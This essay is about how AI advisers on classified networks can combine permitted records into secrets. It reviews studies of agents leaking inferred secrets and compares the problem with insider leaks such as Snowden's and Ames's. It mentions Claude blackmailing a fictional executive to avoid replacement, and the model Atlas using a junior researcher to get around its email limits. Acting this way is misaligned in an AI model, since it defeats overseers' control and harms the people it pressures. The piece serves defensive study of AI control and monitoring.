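An AI adviser can obey every access rule and still learn something that none of its documents contain. It can do this through *aggregation*, which means combining separately permitted pieces of information into something more sensitive than any of them. Human analysts do it too, but a person reads slowly and works with few collections, so one analyst rarely sees all the pieces of a dangerous combination. An adviser that can search everything its user may open lacks that accidental protection.

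### Three records and a sailing date

Suppose a naval logistics office holds three unclassified records about the same two transport ships:

| Record | Content | Ordinary explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Canceled leave notice | The crews may not take leave from June 3 to June 24 | An inspection |
| Fuel order | A barge will fuel both ships at their home port until noon on June 4 | Routine refueling |
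| Port booking | Both ships have berths from 8 a.m. on June 9 at a port 1,920 nautical miles away | A courtesy visit |

Anyone who has all three records can work out when the ships will sail. Public reference books list the ships' top speed as 20 knots, so the 1,920-nautical-mile voyage takes at least 96 hours. To use their berths on time, they must leave by 8 a.m. on June 5, and they can't leave before the fueling ends at noon on June 4. Together, the records narrow the departure window to 20 hours, from the 22 days indicated by the leave notice alone.

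If the ships are carrying troops to an operation, the date is probably Secret. An adviser could come across it during a harmless task, such as checking whether fuel deliveries clash with a maintenance schedule.

The Pentagon knew about this problem by February 2024. That month, Navy Captain M. Xavier Lugo, who led its generative AI task force, described a very similar case, according to DefenseScoop's *CDAO developing ‘classification guide’ for large language models*. Lugo said that someone could combine pieces of unclassified operational information to work out where a unit would be and when. People could do this before language models existed, but he worried about the models' speed and the amount of information they could reach. He also doubted that anyone could trust what a model pieced together. A model might combine unrelated records and infer a sailing date for a voyage that isn't planned.

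The number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of collections. With n collections, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triples, so forty collections give 780 pairs and 9,880 triples. No agency has people review every triple. At ten minutes each, the job would take one reviewer about 41 working weeks, and the collections would have changed long before the end.

An agent can search the same combinations without trying them all. For example, it can take a ship's name from the leave notice and look for it elsewhere. In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built an agent that starts from little more than a person's name and employer and collects scattered public information about that person. Its profiles were over 90 percent accurate, and each took under 10 minutes and cost less than $3. At that price, trying all 9,880 triples would cost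 under $30,000, although searching military records might cost more or less than searching the web.

One of their examples resembles the ship example. Someone posts a conference's acceptance email with their name blanked out. Another post by the same person mentions food near campus and shows their city, which has only one university. A reader can then find the name in the conference's public list of papers.

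### Classification by compilation

In the United States, Executive Order 13526 allows officials to classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals "an additional association or relationship". That relationship must meet the usual standard of harm, and the individual items must not already reveal it. The sailing date would qualify, because none of the three records contains it.

Somebody has to notice the secret, because every source here is unclassified and carrying forward their markings would leave the new document unclassified too. Only an official with original classification authority may decide that something new is secret. An employee without that authority who believes they have produced a secret must protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide. If an adviser put the sailing date in the fourth paragraph of a draft in late May, the employee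 would first have to recognize it as a secret, and the ships could sail before the agency ruled.

Some specialists think agencies should hardly ever classify compilations. Arvin Quist made this case in *Classification of Compilations of Information*, a handbook chapter based on a 1992 article. If every part is open, an adversary can collect the parts too, so classifying the collection costs money and protects nothing. Quist relied on what the Department of Energy's classifiers call the keystone principle, under which at least one piece of a secret must stay classified, however finely the secret is divided. For the two ships, the obvious piece to protect is the port booking.

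Quist also described a puzzle about missile silos. If the location of one silo is unclassified but the locations of all 500 are classified, it is unclear how to mark a list of 23 or 499. Some guides tried to solve this by classifying any "substantially complete" list, but the clerk applying such a guide has to decide how many locations that means, which is an original classification decision the clerk has no authority to make.

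The courts have not settled whether unclassified information can become secret when combined. In a case decided in 1982, a reporter asked for the readiness ratings of all 168 major Army combat units. A single unit's ratings were clearly unclassified under an Army regulation. The trial judge ordered the ratings released, partly because different people could have requested them one unit at a time. An appeals court reversed the decision, deferring to the Army's view that the full set revealed more than the separate ratings did.

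Quist allowed an exception when the compiler adds expert judgment, for example by selecting the reliable items or commenting on them, since the added information may itself be secret. An AI adviser routinely adds such judgment. Listing the three records adds nothing, but an adviser that picks them out of thousands, divides distance by speed and reports a date has done an analyst's work, and the result could be classified even under Quist's strict rule.

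The same chapter advises classifiers to assume that any reader is highly qualified in the field and knows all the related unclassified information. No human reader has fully met that description, but a language model with a search tool comes much closer. Guides written with ordinary readers in mind therefore probably leave too many key pieces of information unclassified.

### The mosaic theory and its abuse

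Judges and government lawyers call this idea the *mosaic theory*, because small tiles make a picture that no single tile shows. Agencies mostly use it to refuse requests under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to government records. The FBI tested the idea in an exercise called Operation Mosaic, which its director, William Webster, described in 1982, according to *Shapiro v. United States Department of Justice*, a 2019 appeals court opinion on FindLaw. The exercise examined how people could combine released records with each other, or with what they already knew, to expose informants and investigations.

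David Pozen, then a law student, wrote the standard critique of the mosaic theory, *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act* (Yale Law Journal, December 2005). In the abstract, reproduced by Free Government Information, Pozen accepts the theory as "essentially valid" but finds that agencies have used it to make claims nobody can disprove. To withhold a record, an agency need only argue that some unknown adversary might combine it with something else. Pozen told WNYC Studios that this reasoning could extend "to pretty much anything".

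Pozen's worst example was *North Jersey Media v. Ashcroft*, a case about deportation hearings after the September 11 attacks. The government wanted to close a whole group of hearings without considering what each one might reveal. The court agreed, reasoning that it could not see the mosaic for itself. By 2005, Pozen knew of only one Freedom of Information case in which the mosaic theory had failed. A reporter had asked how often the FBI used one kind of delayed-notice search warrant, and the judge examined the government's argument and found it too weak.

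In *The Mosaic Theory*, Jaffer (2010) points out that the theory is uncontroversial as a factual claim, but that lawyers usually offer it as an argument for taking some action.

AI advisers can combine scattered facts, as Chen and colleagues showed. But an official who wants to keep an adviser away from embarrassing files could cite the mosaic theory, and would be as hard to refute as the government's lawyers were. An agency could guard against this by requiring the official to name the facts that could be combined and the secret they would reveal.

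AI makes it easier to test a claim that permitted records together reveal a secret. An agency could give an AI agent the records and see whether it finds the secret. Finding it would be strong evidence for the claim, but failing to find it would be weaker evidence against it, because a foreign intelligence service might have a piece of information that the agent lacked.

### Why separate permission checks miss the secret

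Permission software checks whether one user may read one document. It correctly grants access to each of the leave notice, the fuel order and the port booking. The three reveal the secret only when read together, and the software doesn't check combinations.

Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More*, put this precisely. Let O be the set of records an agent has obtained and S a sensitive conclusion. There is an aggregation risk when

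- no single record in O is enough to support S, and
- some subset M of O, containing at least two records, is enough.

For the ships, M contains all three records, and checking them one at a time can establish only the first condition.

Labels don't help either. Under the Bell–LaPadula rules, three records labeled Unclassified { } produce a context labeled Unclassified { }, so the adviser could send the sailing date to anyone on the network. Labels are too strict for an analyst combining {IRAQ} and {NAVY} reports, but they are far too loose here because they record where information came from, not what it implies.

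### What an observer learns from an agent's searches

An agent can give away private information through the questions it asks. *MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 1,001 research tasks, most of which mix invented company files with public web documents. Each task is a chain of questions in which one answer leads to the next question. In the paper's example, an agent searches the web twice for a grocery chain's traffic growth in 2020, finds the figure of 15 percent in a private file, and then searches for something else that involves 15 percent. Each search looks innocent, but an observer who sees all three can guess the private figure.

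The observer in the experiment was another language model. It saw the agent's web searches in order and nothing else. A task counted as a leak if the observer recovered at least part of a private fact. The researchers also tried a prompt that warned the agent about the danger. These are the results for six models, in percent of tasks:

| Model | Tasks completed | Leaks | Leaks with the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
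| Gemma 4 31B | 63.6 | 9.7 | 1.9 |
| Chroma Context-1 | 15.2 | 19.1 | 17.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 48.4 | 33.4 | 27.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 48.7 | 34.0 | 25.5 |
| StepFun 3.5 Flash | 51.4 | 39.6 | 39.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 52.4 | 42.9 | 34.8 |

Gemma completed the most tasks and leaked the least, so agents don't have to leak more to be more useful. The warning helped Gemma a lot but didn't help StepFun. Where it helped, it did so mainly by making agents search the web less often.

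The observer had an unusually clear view of every search for one task, with no other traffic mixed in, so Gurung and colleagues treat the rates as close to an upper bound. But the rates also depend on the choice of judge. On 100 of the tasks, the original judge found leaks in 38.3 percent of Qwen3-4B's runs, while Claude Opus 4.7, acting as both observer and judge, found them in 52.0 percent.

An adviser on a classified network may have no web search, but people outside its compartment may still be able to see its searches. If an adviser working on {IRAQ} queries a library that another office runs, that office's logs record what it asked. The subject of an intelligence inquiry is often secret, and the subject proved the hardest thing to hide. Even after privacy training, the observer could tell what Qwen3-4B was researching in 75.7 percent of runs according to Opus, but only 19.0 percent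 according to the original judge.

### Conclusions nobody asked for

TOP-Bench, an experiment by Qiao and colleagues, tests whether agents reveal sensitive conclusions while doing ordinary work. In one illustration, an assistant prepares an expense report for a user's manager. It finds a restaurant charge, a lunch in the calendar, a contact card showing that the lunch guest recruits for a competitor, and a search for "non-compete validity". The report needs only the cost of the lunch, but the assistant adds that the user may be looking for another job.

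The benchmark has 1,000 such cases. In each one, the agent gets a request and descriptions of six tools, chooses which to use, and then receives prepared results from them. Two to five of the tools each hold both information the task needs and a fragment of the sensitive conclusion. Six agents, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, had an average completion rate of 98.0 percent and revealed the conclusion in 88.6 percent of cases.

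Leaks became more common as the number of pieces rose, from 78.7 percent with two pieces to 93.4 percent with five, although one might expect a conclusion that needs more pieces to be harder to reach. The task also required all five results, so an agent that did its job had every piece.

*The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) spreads the pieces among several agents, which is closer to how a government divides its files. One agent might know each customer's number, another what was bought under each number, and a third which health conditions people have claimed for. Each disclosure is harmless alone, but someone who questions all three agents can learn that John, who has no diagnosed heart condition, has bought equipment to monitor his heart.

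The researchers wrote 119 scenarios with harmless and harmful versions. The attacker, a Qwen3-32B model, received a correct plan for which questions to ask, so the results show what could go wrong with a well-prepared attacker. When the defending agents were also Qwen3-32B and had only their own data to consider, they stopped 31.1 percent of attacks. Harmless requests failed at the same rate, so the defenders were probably not distinguishing attacks from harmless requests.

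### How far these results apply to state secrets

These experiments used invented personal and business data, and their rates would not carry over to a classified network. Qiao and colleagues state that their benchmark does not estimate how often such leaks happen in practice. They built each case so that the fragments supported one conclusion, whereas a real archive contains many records that support none. It may also contain deliberate deception, such as bookings for berths that a military never intends to use.

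State secrets also differ in kind from personal ones. Models are trained on a great deal of text about illness, debt and job hunting, so they recognize the signs. The signs of a planned operation are less common in public text, which should make them harder for a model to interpret, but would also make it harder for the model to recognize its conclusion as a secret. Almost anyone knows that a medical diagnosis is private, but whether a sailing date is classified Secret depends on what the ships are for, which the adviser may not have information about.

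Two findings are likely to hold up better than the rates. The first is that agents that are good at finding and combining information will also combine it when nobody asked them to, because that takes the same skill. The second is that telling a model to be discreet works unevenly. Both findings apply to any archive where the pieces are close enough together for one search to find them.

### Knowing a secret without telling it

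All these experiments mainly count disclosures of inferred secrets, which give leverage to the person who hears them. The adviser's own leverage depends on what it has inferred and can use, even if it tells no one. For example, an adviser that had inferred the sailing date could, without saying why, recommend a schedule that delayed the ships.

Claude's blackmail of the fictional executive Kyle Johnson began when the model connected his affair with the plan to replace Claude. Johnson was in danger from that moment, before the model had sent a message.

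TOP-Bench offers some evidence on how often models reach a sensitive conclusion but leave it out of their answers. Qiao and colleagues ran four models with written reasoning turned on and examined the reasoning and the answers separately. In 440 of 4,000 runs, or 11.0 percent, the sensitive conclusion appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer. An official who read only the answers would have thought those runs were safe. The true share could be higher, because a model may draw a conclusion without writing it down, and the researchers did not examine the models' internal states.

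A model told to keep a secret may still hint at it. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave models a secret word, told them to hide it and asked for a story. A second model then tried to pick which of two stories went with the word. The first models avoided their secret words so noticeably that the avoidance revealed them. Within two model families, larger models leaked more, but short texts such as jokes leaked nothing. This is a much weaker leak than a stated date, since the second model only had to choose between two stories. Still, an adviser given the sailing date could leave traces of it in a long briefing despite orders to keep it out.

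Deleting a session erases what the adviser inferred, but the adviser can infer it again in any later session that gives it access to the same three records. An agency that wants to limit the adviser's leverage therefore has to control which records the adviser can access together.

### Controlling what comes together

The most direct method is to label combinations. An agency could write a rule making any session Secret once it has opened the leave, fuel and port collections, and ordinary software could enforce the rule by tracking what each session has opened. This works well for combinations somebody has thought of, but nobody will think of all 9,880 possible combinations of three collections. The list of rules would also be sensitive, because anyone who read it would learn which collections reveal secrets when combined.

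Withholding a key piece, as Quist recommended, is simpler and also protects against outsiders. But an agency can't always do this, because a commercial port will have its own record of the booking and a fuel supplier has to know when to deliver.

Another method limits how many collections one session may combine. A session confined to five of the forty can form only 10 pairs and 10 triples, but the protection is limited because an agent pursuing a question won't choose its five at random. Even a limit of two collections would allow any dangerous pair. A user can also open a second session and carry over the first answer, much as the reporter in the Army case could have asked for one unit at a time. A weekly limit on each person would be harder to evade, though several people could still pool what they learned.

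Patil and colleagues tested defenses that use the history of earlier questions. The table shows how often defending agents stopped an attack and how often harmless requests succeeded, in percent:

| What the defenders used | Qwen3-32B: attacks stopped | Qwen3-32B: harmless requests | GPT-5: attacks stopped | GPT-5: harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their own data only | 31.1 | 68.9 | 70.5 | 63.6 |
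| A list of dangerous combinations | 35.8 | 76.4 | 75.9 | 64.4 |
| The list and past questions | 29.8 | 64.4 | 92.1 | 64.0 |
| An estimate of what the questioner knows | 88.8 | 57.1 | 94.2 | 61.6 |
| Pooled histories and a vote | 86.5 | 70.2 | 88.0 | 66.3 |

A history alone helped GPT-5 considerably but did not help Qwen. Qwen had the relevant facts but apparently did not connect them until the researchers told it to consider what the questioner already knew. It then blocked far more attacks, but also more harmless requests. When the defenders pooled their histories and any one of them could veto an answer, Qwen stopped nearly as many attacks and did much better on harmless work. These additions made little difference for GPT-5.

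Even the best defenses left about a third of harmless requests unanswered. Some of these would have failed anyway, but that rate would seriously hamper an intelligence agency, whose analysts routinely combine sources.

### Checking what goes out

An agency can also inspect an adviser's output. In MosaicLeaks, a simple filter removed every name it recognized from outgoing searches. An observer who sees "transport ship fuel June" learns much less than one who sees the ship's name. With the filter, Qwen3-4B's leaks fell from 34.0 to 3.8 percent, but task completion also fell, from 48.7 to 42.5 percent.

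Training can preserve usefulness better than a filter can. When Gurung and colleagues trained the same model only to complete tasks, completion rose to 59.3 percent, but leaks rose to 51.8 percent because the model searched more. They then added a penalty, using a small model trained to estimate how much an observer could learn from each batch of searches. The penalty was based on both what the batch revealed on its own and what it added to earlier searches. Leaks fell to 6.5 percent, with completion at 58.1 percent. When the penalty was based only on what each batch revealed on its own, leaks were 15.1 percent.

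Results on TOP-Bench were less encouraging. The best of three cautionary prompts reduced leaks from 81.4 to 69.8 percent with reasoning turned on. Further training of Qwen3-32B reduced leaks from 78.4 to 64.8 percent on 500 separate test cases. The type of task probably explains the difference between the benchmarks. A search can work without a company's name, but a good report often includes whatever seems relevant, so the model has to judge which relevant facts to leave out.

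Output checks do not reduce what the adviser knows, because the filter removes the ship's name only after the model has read it. They protect an agency against observers and careless readers but do very little to limit the adviser's own leverage.

### Who can look for dangerous combinations

A checker has to see all three records to discover that together they reveal a sailing date. It also has to know, or be able to work out, that the ships are on a secret operation. A checker that covers a whole agency therefore needs wider access than anyone it checks, which is what compartments exist to prevent. If the checker is an AI system, the agency has built a system that could infer more secrets by combining records than any adviser it checks.

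Pooling the histories of questions and answers across compartments reduces the problem somewhat. In the system that Patil and colleagues tested, the defenders shared the questions they had received and their answers, but not their private tables. A checker built this way sees only what has already left each compartment, which can be enough to block the answer that would complete a secret. But a record of what every analyst asked and learned would soon be among the most sensitive files in the agency. MosaicLeaks shows how much an observer can reconstruct from the questions alone.

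The checker's refusals also reveal information. If the checker lets the adviser open the leave notice and the fuel order but not the port booking, a user who knows how the system works can guess that the ships' destination is important.

An agency can still limit what a checker does with the information it sees. Ordinary software could handle the known combinations, so that only doubtful cases reach a model. That model could start each case with no memory of earlier ones and no tools, and return only "allow" or "block". It would briefly have access to a great deal of information but could not threaten anyone or save what it saw. It could still steer officials by blocking papers it should have allowed, so people with access to the relevant compartments would need to review a sample of its decisions. There would have to be few reviewers, because each would also see how the pieces fit together.

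## What major leaks showed about clearances and compartments

The people who review such a checker's decisions would see more secrets than almost anyone else in their agency, and the agency would have to trust them. American agencies have often trusted the wrong people with secrets. The table lists seven well-documented cases in which someone with a clearance leaked or sold them.

| Case | Access | Taken or betrayed | Duration | How it came out |
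|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chelsea Manning | Army analyst in Iraq, on SIPRNet | More than 700,000 documents | Several months, 2010 | An online confidant told the authorities |
| Jack Teixeira | Air National Guard computer specialist, on JWICS | Reports on the war in Ukraine, some Top Secret | 14 months, 2022–23 | The documents spread online |
| Edward Snowden | Systems administrator for the National Security Agency (NSA) | About 1.5 million documents | 10 months, 2012–13 | Newspapers published some of them |
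| Vault 7 | Network where the CIA built hacking tools | 180 gigabytes to 34 terabytes | One theft in 2016, unnoticed for about a year | WikiLeaks announced it |
| Aldrich Ames | CIA counterintelligence officer | Nearly all the CIA's Soviet sources | Nearly 9 years, 1985–94 | Investigators traced his money |
| Robert Hanssen | FBI counterintelligence agent | Sources and operations against Moscow | Over 20 years, with breaks, to 2001 | A Russian source supplied evidence |
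| Ana Montes | Senior Cuba analyst in military intelligence | Names of covert agents, among other secrets | 16 years, 1985–2001 | The FBI was looking for a Cuban agent |

### Accounts that opened more than the job required

Chelsea Manning worked as an analyst in Iraq, where she studied local armed groups. Her account on SIPRNet, the network for information classified Secret, also gave her access to State Department cables from embassies worldwide, because agencies had widened access after the September 11 attacks. In early 2010 she copied war reports and about 250,000 cables and gave them to WikiLeaks, a website that publishes leaked documents. One of the first cables WikiLeaks published was about a banking dispute in Iceland. Pistillo and colleagues, who use the case as an example of insider risk, describe her access as authorized. Her account did have permission to open the cables, but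 nobody had asked whether she needed them for her work.

A sergeant who supervised Manning had written memos about her emotional state but had not passed them to commanders. The Army learned of the leak because she confided in a former hacker, who reported her. Afterwards the State Department took its cable database off SIPRNet, and the Pentagon blocked most of the network's computers from writing to removable disks.

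Twelve years later, JWICS, the Top Secret network, had the same weakness. Jack Teixeira maintained computers for an intelligence unit of the Massachusetts Air National Guard. According to the Air Force Inspector General's *Unauthorized Disclosure of National Security Information* (2023), computer specialists like him needed access to JWICS to keep it running but didn't need to read the intelligence on it. His account let him do both. Around February 2022 he began posting secrets to a chat group on Discord. At first he retyped paragraphs, and later he took documents home and photographed them.

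The unit had made this easier by inviting its computer staff to weekly intelligence briefings so they would understand why their work mattered. The Inspector General found that the briefings gave them more secrets than they needed and made it awkward to question anyone's need to know. Many people in the unit believed that a clearance and a JWICS account entitled them to read whatever they could find on that network.

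Colleagues caught Teixeira four times. They saw him reading intelligence reports in the summer of 2022 and copying from one onto a sticky note in September. They told him to shred the note, but nobody checked what was on it or whether he had shredded it. In October he asked such detailed questions at a briefing that leaders wondered where he got his information, and in January 2023 a colleague saw him reading intelligence reports again. Supervisors wrote memos and twice ordered him to stop, but they left his account unchanged. Three people who knew they had to report him to security officials chose not to give the full story. The Air Force Inspector General concluded that a proper report might have shortened the leak by several months.

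The Guard disciplined 15 people and relieved the wing's commander, according to MPR News' *The Air National Guard disciplines 15 members* (2023). The intelligence group's mission was also reassigned to other units.

The Inspector General also found a weakness in the need-to-know rule. The usual definition requires whoever holds the information to decide whether to share it. But when millions of files sit on a network, readers can open them without any holder making that decision. The rules for sensitive compartmented information have since put a duty on readers as well, who may acquire only what their jobs require. Most other security rules have not added this duty.

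### Administrators who could go around the limits

Edward Snowden administered systems as a contractor at an NSA site in Hawaii. The House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016) describes his methods, none of which required advanced computer skills. In July 2012 he started downloading files in bulk with two ordinary programs that administrators used on the network. He gave the programs lists of page addresses, and where the pages had consecutive numbers, he wrote a short script to generate the list. His job included moving large numbers of files between servers, so the copying set off no alarm.

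He then used his administrator's rights to search his colleagues' personal network drives, and he asked several coworkers for their credentials to open files that his own account could not. He also searched the drives of people who were deciding on his application for another job, and he passed an NSA employment test after finding the answers among the files he had taken.

There had been warnings about Snowden. A fellow administrator noticed how much storage he was using, asked about it and accepted a plausible answer. Investigators never contacted his former CIA supervisors during a 2011 background reinvestigation. In 2010 the CIA refused him access because of an entry in a shared clearance database, but the NSA had checked the database before the entry appeared and did not learn about it at the time.

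The House Intelligence Committee thought three fairly simple changes would have greatly reduced the loss or prevented it. The NSA could have automatically detected bulk downloading, disabled removable media on machines that did not need them, and required two people to approve any transfer to such media. The NSA drew up its own list of improvements after the leak, but a year later it had not finished many of them, and four were still outstanding in August 2016. Congress also directed the NSA to adopt a two-person rule for its most powerful administrators and asked the intelligence agencies to reduce the number of such administrators.

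Snowden and other critics reject the House Intelligence Committee's conclusions, according to The Intercept's *Newly Declassified House Intel Report on Snowden Is Rifled With Obvious Falsehoods* (2016). The committee did not interview him and learned only secondhand what his coworkers had said, which is good reason to doubt its account of his character and motives. Its account of how he copied the files is probably more reliable because it draws on the NSA's forensic work. The figure of 1.5 million documents is an estimate of what he removed, and news outlets had published less than 0.1 percent of that by August 2016.

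The CIA's loss was in some ways worse, because the agency failed to notice it. In March 2017 WikiLeaks announced that it had the CIA's hacking tools, which it called Vault 7. The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) found that an employee had stolen them in the spring of 2016 from the network where programmers developed them. Users of that network shared administrator passwords. Most of the tools were not in compartments, and old data stayed available to everyone indefinitely. The network also had no user activity monitoring, so the task force could only estimate the size of the theft, and its highest estimate was almost 190 times its lowest. All of this complied with the agency's rules at the time. The CIA had secured its main office network but left specialized networks largely to the offices that ran them.

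The task force also found that the agency had failed to act in a coordinated way on warning signs about people with access. It recommended dividing the tools and the staff who worked on them, with strict need-to-know for each part. In 2022, a jury convicted Joshua Schulte, a former CIA programmer with a long grievance against colleagues and managers.

An administrator can gain leverage without taking any secrets. Pistillo and colleagues cite the case of Terry Childs, San Francisco's principal network engineer, who denied the city administrative control over parts of its fiber-optic network. In 2008 he withheld the passwords for more than a week before giving them to the mayor.

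### Specialists who needed the secrets they betrayed

Need-to-know could have done much less about Aldrich Ames. In 1983 the CIA put him in charge of a counterintelligence branch for Soviet operations. His job was to look for signs that Moscow had discovered the agency's sources, so he needed to know who they were. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994), the job let him get access to every CIA operation involving Soviet intelligence officers worldwide.

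Ames was in debt, and in April 1985 he offered the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, a little information for $50,000. He later said he had meant to do it only once. On June 13 he carried five to seven pounds of messages, roughly 500 to 700 sheets of office paper, out of headquarters in plastic bags and handed them over. They identified more than ten important sources. The handover was far smaller than Snowden's leak, which would have made a pile more than three miles high if printed, but the CIA lost almost all its Soviet sources, and ten of them were executed. Ames admitted that he had exposed some of them partly because they could have told the CIA about him.

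Ames drank heavily, once left a briefcase of secret papers on the subway, and bought a $540,000 house with cash on a salary of less than $70,000. He told colleagues that his wife's family was rich. He passed polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991. The 1991 examiners had not seen the results of a new background investigation, in which one coworker said it would be no surprise if Ames turned out to be a spy. Even after his wealth attracted attention, the CIA moved him to a post where he could identify almost every double agent the United States was running.

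In 1991 a joint CIA and FBI team listed 198 employees who had access to the lost cases and picked 29 for closer study. The team eventually matched deposits in Ames's bank accounts to his meetings with a Soviet diplomat. The FBI arrested him in February 1994.

The Senate Intelligence Committee recommended that the CIA randomly search people leaving its buildings and control the copying of files to disks. It wanted employees to report any colleague who sought secrets without an apparent reason. It also asked the CIA to review how it compartmented its secret operations, keep an automated record of each employee's access, and promptly review the access of anyone under suspicion.

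Robert Hanssen had a similar job at the FBI and sold secrets to Moscow for longer. He searched the bureau's case files for his own name to see whether anyone suspected him. His brother-in-law, also an FBI agent, had reported suspicions about his money in 1990, but the report led to nothing. For years investigators concentrated on an innocent CIA officer. Graves notes that routine monitoring did not catch Hanssen. The FBI eventually identified him using evidence, some of it physical, from a Russian source.

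The Justice Department Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance* examined the failure and made 21 recommendations on how the FBI looks for spies in its own ranks, works with the Justice Department, protects its sources, runs its internal security and manages espionage cases.

Ana Montes, a Cuba specialist at the Defense Intelligence Agency, spied for Cuba because she opposed American policy in Latin America, and she took no money beyond expenses. She memorized what she read at work and typed it up at home instead of taking documents, so controls on printing and copying could not have stopped her. A colleague reported a suspicion about her in 1996. A security official interviewed her, learned nothing useful and set the case aside. Four years later, the official heard that the FBI was looking for an unidentified Cuban agent and remembered her. The FBI arrested her in September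 2001, before she could see plans for the war in Afghanistan.

The Montes case led to a Top Secret inquiry, the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Review of the Actions Taken to Deter, Detect and Investigate* (2005). Montes wrote assessments of Cuba as well as reading them, and she contributed to a 1998 Pentagon report that Cuba posed no significant military threat. It is very hard to tell how far she slanted that conclusion, if at all, because many analysts who were not spies agreed with it, and access records can't settle the question. Like Philby, she was in a position to influence how her own side understood its adversary.

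Low-tech copying still happens. In May 2025 the FBI arrested Nathan Laatsch, a computer specialist in the Defense Intelligence Agency's insider threat division. Prosecutors accused him of copying secrets by hand onto notepaper and trying to give them to a friendly foreign government.

### Where limits did reduce the damage

Access limits worked in parts of several of these cases. None of the cables that Manning leaked were Top Secret, because SIPRNet does not carry Top Secret material. In an earlier job, Snowden tried and failed to get information about the war in Iraq that was unrelated to his work.

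Vault 7 comes closest to a direct comparison of stronger and weaker protection, because the same network held material under both. The CIA's programmers kept finished versions of their tools in a better-protected folder called Gold. WikiLeaks published material from the less protected parts, but the CIA judged with moderate confidence that WikiLeaks did not have Gold. This is decent evidence that a barrier inside a network can work. But Gold was also several terabytes, which made it harder to copy, so the better protection may not be the only reason.

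The Ames case is weaker evidence for compartmentalization than it first seems. In January 1986, after losing several sources, the CIA's Soviet division limited knowledge of its new cases to a handful of people, and the new sources appeared to survive. But Ames had left his post for language training the previous October and moved to Rome that summer, so he might not have learned about many of the new cases under the old rules either. The apparent success was also falsely reassuring. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee, some officials later concluded that whatever had caused the losses was no longer a problem, while Ames went on selling secrets for eight more years.

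Compartments could also have made him easier to find. Investigators had to start with 198 people because so many had access to the lost cases. If only 20 people had known about each case, and the group had differed from case to case, comparing the lists would probably have left only a few names.

These cases can't show how well clearances and compartments work overall. About four million Americans hold clearances, and inquiries don't cover the leaks that were prevented because someone lacked access to a file, so the published cases greatly overrepresent failures. Some failures are also missing from the record. The CIA admitted that it might still not have known about the Vault 7 theft if the thief had given the tools to a foreign state instead of publishing them. Harold Martin, a contractor whom Pistillo and colleagues also mention, had been taking secret papers and files home for about two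 decades, keeping them in his house and car, before the FBI searched the house in 2016.

### Removing access and limiting volume

The lesson that applies most directly to AI advisers is to remove unneeded access, which should be easier with software than with people. Teixeira's unit gave its computer staff intelligence briefings partly to raise morale. An AI agent that maintains servers does not need to be told why its work matters. The agency can let it manage the machines while keeping the reports on them encrypted.

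An agency can also act on suspicion more easily when the adviser is an AI than when it is a person. CIA officials worried that they could not keep limiting Ames's access without alerting him to the investigation. If an AI adviser behaves oddly, the agency can suspend it immediately and run copies of it on the same task to see whether they behave the same way. If the suspicion is wrong, the agency loses some work but doesn't ruin an innocent person's career. The FBI nearly did that to a CIA officer it suspected before Hanssen.

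Teixeira's supervisors told him to stop but left the files open to him. An agency makes the same mistake if it tells an AI adviser to ignore files outside its task but still lets it search them. In Anthropic's blackmail experiment, direct instructions reduced misuse but did not end it. The agency should instead block access to those files through permissions, which work whether or not the model follows its instructions.

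The rule that readers should acquire only the information their job requires is harder to apply to AI advisers, because retrieval software picks the reports without either the official or the model judging that they are needed. An agency that wants the rule to cover AI advisers has to build it into the search, for example with separate project libraries or case numbers.

Limits on volume also carry over well to AI advisers, with some adjustment. Snowden removed about 1.5 million documents in roughly 307 days, or nearly 4,900 a day. A limit of 200 a day would have held him to about 61,000, or 4 percent of the actual leak. That would still be a huge leak, but he would have had to choose what to take. Few human analysts open 200 documents in a day, but an AI adviser might search several thousand to answer one question, so the same limit would make it useless.

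An agency therefore can't set an AI adviser's limit by looking at what people normally read. It would have to set a limit for each kind of task, and it could be much stricter about what the adviser sends out than about what it reads. An adviser may need to read 3,000 reports to write a two-page summary, but it has no reason to send all those reports anywhere. Such limits are worth having against bulk theft, though they would not have stopped Ames, who needed only a few hundred pages.

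### Treating an agent as an administrator

An AI agent that can search every folder, move files between servers and run programs has access more like Snowden's in his Hawaii job than a junior analyst's. Large transfers are part of its ordinary work, so they will not look suspicious, and it may be able to change the settings that are supposed to restrict it. Officials tend to think of an AI adviser as a junior analyst, which is a fair comparison for a chatbot that summarizes what someone pastes into it.

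Agencies could start by applying to AI advisers the controls they adopted for administrators after Snowden, such as having fewer administrators and requiring a second approval for dangerous actions. That approval should come from a person or a different company's model. Agencies should require it for only a few actions, such as exporting data or changing permissions, so that approvers stay careful.

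AI could also bring back the problem of shared passwords. If forty agents use one service account, the logs will record that the account opened a file but not which agent did so or for whom. Each agent needs its own identity, tied to the official it is working for. Snowden also got past some limits by asking coworkers for their credentials. Similarly, Atlas, the model in Lynch and colleagues' scenario, could not email outside auditors, so it found a junior researcher who could post the question for it. Staff should refuse an agent's request for access just as they would refuse a colleague's, and probably with less hesitation, because a properly designed agent never needs someone else's password.

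Several of these insiders used their access to protect themselves. Snowden read files about his own job application, Hanssen checked whether he was under suspicion, and Ames betrayed the people who could have exposed him. An AI adviser that can read the plans for its own testing or replacement could do something similar, as Claude did in the blackmail experiment. An agency can withhold those records with almost no effect on the adviser's work, since hardly any task requires them.

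### Motives and punishment

Pistillo and colleagues describe the insider risk from AI models as "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from human insiders. The comparison is reasonable if they mean the damage a model could do, but it is a poor guide to prevention because much of the system for preventing human betrayal depends on human motives.

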